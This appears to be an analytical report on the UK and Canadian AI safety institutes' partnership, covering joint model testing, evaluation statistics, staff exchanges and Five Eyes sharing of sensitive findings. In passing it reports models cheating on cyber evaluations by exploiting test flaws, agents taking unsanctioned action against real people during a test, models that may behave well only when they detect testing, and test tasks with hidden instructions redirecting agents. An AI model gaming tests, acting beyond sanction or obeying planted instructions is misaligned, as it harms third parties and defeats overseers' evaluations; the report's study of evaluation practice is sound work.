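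This was a slow start for a C$27 million agreement, which would average about C$6 million a year. But a new programme needs time to choose projects, and the total may leave out running costs. The National Research Council had started 13 projects by late 2025, according to a briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Their subjects include deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new benchmarks for testing models.

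There is no public evidence that the institute has tested an American company's frontier model before its release. It gained some access to OpenAI in 2026, after a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not alerted the police. Solomon met the company's chief executive in March, and the government said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office.

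On 10 April Solomon said the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). The term is vague, but given what had happened, it most likely means the company's procedures for spotting dangerous users and deciding when to call the police. The institute could learn a lot from these about how OpenAI handles threats, but very little about what its next model can do.

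Canada obtained access to Claude Mythos in June, two months after the UK institute had evaluated it. But BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reported that this access runs through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. The centre may let the Canadian institute use the model, but neither has announced that. GovTech Review listed Anthropic's arrangements with foreign safety institutes that spring, and none was with Canada.

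The institute has published little under its own name. With other members of the international network, it released model test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools in February 2025, and a research agenda on AI-generated content that July. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, appeared on 8 July 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That was almost twenty months after the institute's launch. Such disclosure is useful because results from two institutes are hard to compare unless both explain how they got them.

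### Is Canada mainly a recipient?

The October statement pairs Canadian research with British testing, but the partnership could be seen as Britain helping Canada. Britain has the experienced testers, most of the money and access to unreleased models. At the exchange rate the governments used for the Alignment Project in 2025, the extra £120 million is worth about C$219 million, more than twice everything Canada has promised its institute since 2024.

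British ministers have sometimes talked as if they shared this view. When Kendall named Canada as a partner in April, she also said that many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute's work, Reuters reported.

Good testing depends on methods, and Canadian researchers are unusually good at inventing them. The Canadian government says the country has 10 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada ranks the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a group of leading academics, third in the world for research impact per person, behind Google and a Max Planck institute in Germany.

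These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the government that published them also funds much of this research, and because the figures cover AI research in general. An excellent paper on weather forecasting would raise Canada's score without helping anyone test a model for dangerous capabilities.

Bei Jiang works on estimating rare failures, a problem every testing institute has. The Vector Institute has assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Bengio's research on the hidden reasons for a model's answers could help testers judge whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

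Britain may not need a partnership to benefit from this work. Academics publish their methods, and British officials can read them for free. The Alignment Project has also given a grant directly to Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. Canada's strength is mostly in its universities and independent institutes, so the Canadian institute can introduce Britain to researchers there but can't offer their work as its own.

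A closer partnership could still put the people who design methods in contact with the people who have frontier models to try them on, which open publication doesn't do. A statistician with a new way of estimating rare failures, for example, needs records from many real tests. The UK institute may have such records, and it would gain a better method in return for sharing them. If the Canadian institute really has studied all of OpenAI's protocols, it may also know more than the UK institute about how a major developer handles dangerous users, which would be useful to the British team on criminal misuse.

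The objection is mostly right about access to models and test results, where Canada currently has little to offer, but it is much weaker on methods. The new C$50 million could make the partnership more equal, but if Canada spent it mainly on repeating British tests, it would duplicate what the UK already does well and neglect its own strength in methods.

### What neither institute can do

Neither institute appears to have the power to make a company hand over a model or to stop the company from releasing it. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan, by then the UK's AI minister, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office. He would hardly have needed to ask this if his officials could block a release.

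Narayan also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government had the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in mind that day, which ministers want to use to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They said they would explore strengthening it against AI risks, including loss of control, and would consider how companies or operators might report serious incidents and near misses. Even if Parliament agreed to all of this, a duty to report incidents and near misses would not give the institute a right to test a model before one occurred.

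Canada came closer to binding rules. When Champagne launched the institute, the government expected it to work alongside the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Two months later the bill died when the parliamentary session ended, according to AI Governance Tracker. A voluntary code of conduct from 2023 remained the main federal means of holding AI companies to account, and 51 organisations had signed it by March 2025.

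In AI for All, the government promised new privacy and online safety laws. These may restrict what AI companies do with personal data or how their chatbots interact with children, but the government did not propose giving the institute any power over releases. Karadeglija reported that in April Solomon did not directly say whether the online safety law would cover AI chatbots.

Both institutes therefore depend on the consent of the companies they examine. A developer that dislikes a result can refuse the next test, which gives the testers a reason to be tactful. A minister can sometimes get further by applying pressure, as Canada's dealings with OpenAI show. Before the institute gained access to the protocols, Solomon warned the company that it must protect children "or the hammer comes down". But that pressure followed a massacre, and he could not count on the same leverage when a company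 was merely about to release a new model.

### The two institutes side by side

| | UK AI Security Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | November 2023; new name in February 2025 | November 2024 |
| Parent department | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, since November 2024 |
| Legal basis | No apparent statute (October 2026) | No apparent statute (October 2026); no regulatory authority (early 2025) |
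| Budget | Extra £120 million, period not given (October 2026) | C$50 million over five years (November 2024); another C$50 million, period not given (June 2026) |
| Staff | No headcount with the new funding (October 2026) | No headcount at launch (November 2024); more than 55 experts in CIFAR's programme (2025) |
| Computing power | Priority access to part of the AI Research Resource (May 2024) | None of its own mentioned at launch (November 2024) |
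| Research programme | In-house testing (October 2026); 60 Alignment Project awards and 20 systemic safety grants | 12 CIFAR projects worth C$2.4 million (2025); 13 National Research Council projects (late 2025) |
| Unreleased models | Tests them by agreement with developers (October 2026) | No public evidence of access (October 2026); access to OpenAI's "protocols" (April 2026) |
| Publications | Report on AI capabilities (December 2025); best practice on evaluation planned for July 2026 | Joint test results (February 2025); joint research agenda (July 2025); first blog post (July 2026) |

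## Testing AI models together and exchanging staff

Britain and Canada have tested AI models together before, but only in exercises with seven other participants, and Canada's share of the work was small. There is no public record of the two institutes testing a model as a pair. Britain has done this with the United States since 2024, so that cooperation is the best guide to what Britain and Canada are now "exploring".

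### Britain's joint tests with the United States

The British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024, seven weeks before Britain and Canada announced their own partnership. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the British and American institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information as far as laws and contracts allowed, and "explore personnel exchanges". Britain and Canada used almost the same words about staff two and a half years later. The UK institute (AISI) described the plan with the Americans more firmly in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, writing that the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers".

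The institutes soon did more than the minimum on testing. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports the results, which cover biology, cyber attacks, software development and safeguards. The evaluation was only loosely joint. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". Separate tests can cover more ground, but where they measure different things, one team's results can't be used to check the other's.

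In December 2024 the institutes published a second test, in which they assessed the abilities of OpenAI's o1 in biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The latest known joint test dates from July 2026. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, an abbreviation that also fits the Canadian institute). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to make available for anyone to download. The testers used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and a 32-step attack path. Kimi K3 completed the path in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access to the network, TechInformed reported. On a separate set of 41 tasks, leading American models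 produced 20 full exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none, according to The Decoder.

### The international network

Canada has gained its experience of joint testing in a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links the new name to a greater emphasis on rigorous and comparable measurement. The UK coordinates the network in 2026.

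The members ran their first joint exercise in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Canada took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third and largest exercise focused on AI agents, which are models that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks in many steps. The network published the results to accompany its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

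Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary chores with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused a criminal task, or completed an ordinary one without falling into the trap. On average, the stronger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the weaker one about 23 per cent. These figures are rough, because each model attempted the tasks only once in each language, and a gap of two percentage points within a language amounts to about three tasks.

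The UK led the other half, on cyber attacks. British, Australian and EU testers gave two openly available models 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers varied one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results. They were more interested in how to test agents than in how these models scored.

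According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the Canadian team translated tasks, judged the agents' behaviour and helped analyse the records of the cyber tests. Machines did some of this work badly. Automated graders disagreed with human ones most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Telugu is one of the languages Canada has contributed to the network's tests. Canada did not run any of the tests, so this is still a modest record for an institute that is supposed to start evaluating models itself.

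Two members, South Korea and Singapore, also finished a bilateral exercise in January 2026 that tested whether agents can do everyday multi-step jobs without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Countries can therefore run a joint test without an American partner or a long history of testing on both sides.

### How two institutes can disagree about one model

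To jointly test how well a new frontier model can attack computer networks, the British and Canadian institutes first need access to the same version of it. If the model is unreleased, the developer has to agree, and an agreement with the British institute may not cover the Canadian one. Developers also keep revising a model until its release, and they can switch off its safeguards for testers. If the British institute has a version without safeguards while the Canadian institute has the public one, the Canadian testers will record refusals where the British testers record successful attacks, and each result will be correct only for the version tested.

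Next they have to agree on the risk they are testing for. "Cyber capability" is too vague, as the Kimi K3 results show. A team that gave the model only the 41 exploit tasks would have reported a score of zero, while a team that used only the simulated network would have reported that the model could sometimes take over a small company's systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from NAAIMES, advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, and to measure its components separately.

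Then the institutes choose the tasks and the software to run them. In the cyber half of the 2025 exercise, the choice of puzzle collection affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied. The two models also ran into bugs in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI said those tasks were still solvable by other routes, but that the bugs may have lowered the scores. If one institute fixes a bug that the other doesn't notice, they may report different results for the same model.

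The testing software is easier to share than the tasks, because the UK institute gives away its framework, Inspect. Sharing the tasks is riskier. If they leak onto the internet, developers may train future models on them, even by accident, and those models will then score higher because they have seen the tasks before. An institute with good private tasks therefore has a reason to limit who sees them, even among allies.

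Capability elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, is the hardest step to standardise. A model may fail because it can't do the task, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. When UK AISI and US AISI tested o1, it often had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. It would have scored lower without these changes, and the institutes still warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

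According to the network's guide, whether both institutes should use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should keep the prompts and settings fixed if they want to learn whether a particular prompt suits a model. If they want to find out what the model can do, they should look for whatever works best and record each change and its effect. In the second case, two good teams will end up with different set-ups, and the more skilful team will get the higher score. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more informative, since a determined attacker would also keep trying.

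Testers also have to decide how much computing a model can use, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the 2025 exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. But by 2026 the UK institute had found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears in tests, according to a summary in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. A limit that barely affected older models' results could therefore lead testers to underestimate a newer model.

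Testers who work together can still misreport a result. The 2025 exercise varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One of the two models did worse at high temperatures, and the other barely changed. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as Model E, but UK AISI's summary of the same exercise names Model F. One of them must have mixed up the labels. The error is small, but a tester who relied on the wrong account would adjust the wrong model.

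Testers can easily score whether a model reaches the end of a simulated network, but judging its behaviour is much harder. The 2025 exercise used two other AI models as automated graders, and they disagreed with the human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In some of these, an agent had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, while some automated graders passed it because it had not finished. Human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another.

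Cheating by models makes scoring even harder. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the test, and one institute counts that success while the other excludes it, their totals will differ even though they observed the same behaviour.

The two institutes also need to agree on how to count repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If one institute reported 30 per cent and the other 97 per cent, readers would think they had tested different models. The choice matters in practice because about half of the 79 Intercode puzzles in the 2025 exercise had mixed results, with each model solving them on some attempts and failing on others.

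The network's guide gives its firmest advice on scoring. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders when they compare results, and should check automated grading against human judgement on a sample. But the guide covers only existing automated tests and leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, which a partnership on AI security needs most. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. Until then, Britain and Canada would have to write much of their protocol themselves.

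### Six out of ten against nine out of ten

If the London institute recorded 6 successes in 10 runs of the test and the Ottawa institute recorded 9 in 10, even a gap this large may be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. The two institutes had 15 successes and 5 failures across 20 runs. If it made no difference who ran the test, these results would be split between the institutes at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose London's ten runs. London gets six successes or fewer in 28,028 of them, and nine or more, an equally uneven split, in another 28,028. The two-sided p-value is therefore 56,056 out of 184,756, or about 0.30, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about three experiments out of ten. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

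With 60 successes in 100 runs against 90 in 100, the percentages are the same as before, but the p-value is only about two in a million. Luck is no longer a sensible explanation, so the two tests must differ in some way.

A p-value of 0.30 doesn't show that the institutes agree, because ten runs each are too few to detect even a large difference reliably. If Ottawa's set-up really produced 90 per cent and London's 60, the institutes would get a p-value below 0.05 only about 15 per cent of the time with that many runs.

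One remedy is to pool the institutes' runs, which gives 15 successes in 20, or 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, is about 53 to 89 per cent, compared with about 31 to 83 per cent for London's ten runs alone. But pooling only makes sense if both institutes used the same model version, tasks, token limit and scoring. If they didn't, 75 per cent is an average of two different experiments. The pooled figure in the larger example, 150 in 200, would then look very precise without describing either institute's test.

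The institutes should instead look for the cause of a gap that size, and the quickest way is to swap protocols. If London gets 90 per cent with Ottawa's prompts, the prompts explain the difference. If it still gets 60 per cent, they should next check the model version and the test network. They can do this only if each has kept a full record of what it did. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises the network's advice to keep versions of the code and record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. Better still, the institutes should exchange protocols and decide whether to pool the results before the first run, so that nobody can choose the more flattering option afterwards.

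Published results often rest on samples as small as the one in this example. Kimi K3's one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The newer one finished 6 of 10 attempts and the older one 3 of 10. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so these counts alone do not show that the newer version was better. (It also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved, which is stronger evidence.)

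Seah and colleagues found that five attempts per task were nearly as informative as ten when they averaged results over dozens of puzzles. A test on a single large network needs more runs because it has no other tasks to average over.

### Who gets to see the results

The developer needs to see the test results early enough to fix any problems. The two governments may want to keep some results from hostile states, but the public needs enough detail to judge whether the test was sound.

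These interests conflict. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members had agreed by February 2026 that evaluators should report their methods so that others can repeat the work, but had not agreed on what to withhold. In its July blog post, the Canadian institute argued for openness about the purpose and methods of a test, and for withholding details that could help an attacker or spoil the test, such as cyber datasets and ways around a model's safeguards.

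This is a sensible line, but if evaluators withhold the tasks, outsiders cannot repeat the test and have to trust the result. A partner institute could see the withheld material and publicly confirm that the test supports the conclusion, without anyone outside government having to see the dangerous parts.

### What Britain brings, and why it needs checking

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published the results of its hardest test of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier network, The Last Ones, it has no planted way in, and its security is stronger.

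The institute tested three OpenAI models working without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
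| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Canada has nothing comparable. The UK institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute also had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. Its staff have years of experience with this work. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, written by staff member Ghanem in early 2025, describes how the institute had moved from public hacking puzzles to its own networks, with realistic layouts and defensive tools.

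The result is impressive, but the test conditions limit what it shows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the test doesn't show whether the models could escape notice in a real company. Nor does it show what they could do with their public safeguards on. However, the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than this network required.

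The institute also made a set-up error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold. This makes it hard to tell how much of their success came from breaking in and how much from moving around once inside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

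More runs would not have exposed the error, because a faulty starting point would have helped the models every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would achieve that only about 3 per cent of the time. Adding more reviewers does not guarantee that such an error will be found either, as an outside firm and a government agency had already worked on the network. A design review shows whether the plan is sound, but someone also has to check that the finished network matches it.

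A second team could do that. Before the first run, Canadian testers could list everything the model can reach and compare the list with the written plan. They could also build their own copy from that plan, though it would take much longer. They should not run a finished copy from London without checking it, because they would repeat the error and get the same result, which both governments would take as confirmation.

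Computing costs would hardly be an obstacle to joint testing. At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, and a hundred to about $17,000. Time is more limited, since the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI published its system card, the model's safety document, on 17 November. A partner that needed two weeks to approve a protocol would have missed the chance to influence the release.

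### Exchanging staff

A written protocol specifies which prompt a new team should use, but not when to distrust a score of zero. When a model stops halfway through a test, the task may be too hard, a broken tool may have confused the model, or the model may have given up early. In the 2025 exercise, one model tended to abandon difficult puzzles long before its token limit, while the other kept going unproductively until it ran out of tokens. Someone who has read hundreds of records of test runs will spot such patterns quickly. People mostly learn this skill by working next to someone who already has it, which is the best argument for secondments.

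Testing safely is another skill that is hard to learn from documents. In 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its testing environment, and kept Zero Energy off the internet. A Canadian team about to run dangerous tests for the first time would learn more from spending a few months with the people who handled that incident than from reading their report.

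British testers could learn from postings in Canada too, for instance with the statisticians who work on rare failures.

Security clearance is one likely reason governments keep "exploring" staff exchanges rather than carrying them out. The UK institute works closely with the security services, so a Canadian visitor would need British vetting, or British officials would have to rely on a Canadian clearance. The two countries are used to this in intelligence work, but many of the researchers in Canada's programme work at universities and have probably never needed a clearance. Vetting can take months, so a visitor on a six-month posting might spend much of it waiting for access.

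Pay is another problem. Someone on secondment usually stays on the home employer's payroll, so a Canadian official could be living in London on an Ottawa salary unless one of the institutes makes up the difference. The Canadian institute would also have to do without one of its few experienced people. It might not get them back, because AI companies pay far more than governments and look for people who have spent a year testing frontier models.

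The developers' confidentiality terms may be the hardest obstacle. A company that lets the UK institute test an unreleased model has not necessarily agreed to show it to another government's employees. The British and American governments recognised this in 2024, when they made their information sharing subject to contracts. Without the developer's consent, the institute would have to keep a Canadian secondee away from the work they had come to learn. The simplest solution is to cover visiting staff in the agreements with developers from the start, but a company may reasonably ask how it would benefit.

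Short visits would avoid some of these difficulties, and the network already arranges something similar. CAISI hosted members for technical exchanges in San Diego in December 2025, and the members met again in Seoul in July 2026. A few days of workshops can't replace months of working side by side, but they let testers learn whom to contact about an odd result.

Neither institute appears to have announced a British–Canadian test or staff exchange since the renewal. The UK institute's list of publications up to 26 October includes agreements with Australia and Germany from earlier in the year but no joint work with Canada, and the published accounts of Zero Energy mention no Canadian role. By early December, less than eight weeks had passed since the renewal, so the lack of announcements is not yet a sign of failure.

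The two institutes could most easily start with a model that anyone can download, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. Both could run the same version without asking the developer, and visiting staff could work on it without seeing a company's secrets. Britain could lend one of its older simulated networks, and each team could do fifty or a hundred runs under a protocol agreed in advance.

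## Sharing sensitive information and lessons on resilience

British and Canadian officials can talk openly about how they test AI models, but some of the results are too sensitive to send by ordinary email. For example, an unreleased model might be able to break into a type of controller that runs the pumps in many water plants. The developer would treat this finding as confidential because it reveals what a future product can do. Security agencies might classify it, especially if they knew that a hostile state was interested in such controllers. Attackers could use the finding even without the model, since knowing which device has a flaw saves them most of the search.

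The commercial secret loses most of its value when the model goes on sale, perhaps a few weeks later, but the danger to the water plants lasts until engineers have updated or replaced the controllers, which could take years. A publication date that suits the company may therefore be far too early for the plants.

### How a finding could get stuck on the way to Canada

Suppose the developer is American and its staff notice the ability first, a month before release. They tell the UK institute, which tests the company's models by agreement, and the institute's testers confirm that the attack works. Canadian water plants use the same controller, so the institute wants to warn the Canadian government.

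It first needs the developer's consent, because the testing agreement may not cover Canada. The developer has reasons to hesitate, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely and it gains little by telling a second government about a problem it hasn't fixed. It might refuse, or allow only a summary that describes the weak controller and leaves out the model. The summary would be enough for the water plants, but the Canadian institute studies AI models and would learn very little from it.

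The finding may then become classified. Because it concerns water supplies, the UK institute also tells the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps to defend British networks. If the NCSC knows from intelligence that a hostile state has been probing these controllers, it will want to combine the two facts in one report. That report would be more useful, but it could reveal how GCHQ learned of the probing, so only people with the right clearance may read it. This probably excludes many of the academics in the Canadian institute's programme.

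The NCSC can still send the report to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency. But intelligence agencies generally let whoever supplied a piece of information decide who else may see it, a principle called originator control. The Cyber Centre therefore has to ask the UK before it shows the report to the Canadian institute or to the city that runs a water plant, so the warning could reach the Canadian government without reaching any water plants. If the intelligence about the hostile state came from the United States, the UK has to ask the US before it sends that part to Canada at all.

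Officials can avoid some of these problems. They can write a second version without the secret parts and clear it for wider use. Before testing starts, when there are no bad findings to keep private, the UK institute can ask the developer for permission to share results with named partners. The Cyber Centre could tell the plants to take the controller off the internet without explaining why. That would be quick, but a plant manager with a small budget may ignore unexplained advice.

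The two governments' October statement contains no rules on consent or onward sharing. They may have confidential rules, and their intelligence agencies have long experience handling each other's secrets. The AI institutes are the ones that deal with the developers, and they have much less such experience.

### What the Five Eyes channels add

The governments want to use Five Eyes channels for what the Cabinet Office called "sensitive reporting". The NCSC and the Cyber Centre are the obvious bodies to handle reporting on cyber threats, but a finding about biological weapons would probably need to go to other bodies as well.

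Agencies at both ends of the intelligence channel have cleared staff and secure systems, so scientists at the two institutes can use it to pass on the small share of findings that they could not otherwise send. They can discuss prompts and scoring without it. The channel also brings in the NCSC and the Cyber Centre, which can compare what a model did in a test with what attackers are doing on real networks, and then advise the organisations at risk.

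In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said that it dealt directly with AI vendors and took part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive work. The Centre could therefore hear about a dangerous capability from the developer without Britain's help.

This arrangement could leave out the Canadian AI institute. In Britain, the AI institute and the NCSC already work together on cyber tests. In Canada, the Cyber Centre has the secure channel and the access to Mythos, while the AI institute is part of the industry ministry. Unless the Cyber Centre passes on what it receives, the most important British findings may never reach the institute that the partnership is supposed to support.

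### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

In October, the governments gave only one example of Five Eyes work on AI, a public call to action that the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies had issued jointly. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, published it under the date 22 June as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* has six signatories. Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for the UK, each as head of a national cyber security centre. The US signatories were David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

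They warned that frontier AI models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. AI was making attacks easier for less capable people, and it was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They told boards and executives to treat this as a business risk and not leave it to technical staff, and asked them to take five practical steps:

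- Cut unnecessary access and connections to the outside, and isolate systems that don't need to be exposed.
- Install security updates faster, especially on operational systems that usually wait a long time for them.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
- Test plans for responding to incidents, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

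They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, for example to find flaws earlier and to spot unusual behaviour.

The agencies admitted that the five steps were not new. This is reasonable if AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster, because existing defences still work for organisations that apply them in time. But the call gives no figures and names no models, so readers had to trust the agencies' timescale of months. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was a little more specific, saying that defenders' time to respond had shrunk in some cases from days or weeks to hours. It also asked organisations to report suspected incidents as soon as possible.

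### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Less than two months after the renewal, governments shared a highly sensitive finding. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

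The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods rather than patch the software. The recommended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics, which doesn't have the same weaknesses.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Recent months, exact dates secret | Anthropic and OpenAI | Found the weaknesses and told the US government |
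| No later than 3 December | US government | Told the NCSC through classified channels |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| 2 December | NCSC | Urged British organisations to act in line with its existing timetable |
| 3 December | NCSC | Confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid |
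| 5 December | Cyber Centre | Published advice and reassurance for Canadians |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Said publicly that their researchers had found the weaknesses |

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the American agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. It listed several encryption methods for them to remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

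Many people were confused because Anthropic had published separate research two days earlier on a theoretical attack against a type of post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC had already said this research did not threaten the new standards (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the newly disclosed discovery concerned other algorithms, which were already in use.

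Whitehouse would not name them or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner, and that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. This is roughly how originator control looks from the outside. The British agency could vouch for the finding but left the Americans to decide how much to reveal about it. (It may also have had its own reasons for saying little.)

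Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment and said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

Canada spoke later and more vaguely. On 3 December, Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, listed American, British and Australian agencies, but no Canadian one. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) that recent AI research "could affect the security of some types of cryptography". It said there was no evidence of a broad compromise and that Canadians could keep trusting the encryption they use. Unlike Whitehouse, it did not confirm a particular discovery, and it does not appear to have said whether the United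 States or Britain had briefed it.

Canada may well have known more than it said, since CSE belongs to the same intelligence partnership as the NSA and GCHQ, but the public evidence can't show whether it did. The Cyber Centre could have written the same cautious text whether it knew everything and had promised to keep quiet or knew only what was in the news.

No public account mentions either AI institute or credits the UK–Canada partnership with any part in the exchange. The only documented transfer to Britain came from the United States. It shows that a Five Eyes member can share an AI finding through a classified channel, but that channel existed before the renewal and would very probably have carried the finding without it.

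### What the secrecy costs

If the companies had published their methods, criminals and hostile states could have copied them while much of the internet still relied on the weak algorithms. But organisations would have had less reason to hurry if everyone had stayed silent. A classified briefing allowed the NCSC to confirm the discovery publicly while revealing little that attackers could use.

The people who had to do the work received very little information. *Fears over AI's threat to encryption spark a race* (Balakrishnan, McIntyre and Reevely, 2026) described the American warnings as alarming and vague. Karl Holmqvist, who runs the Canadian security company Lastwall, compared the situation to the Y2K bug, when programmers had to fix old software before the year 2000, though that time everyone knew the deadline.

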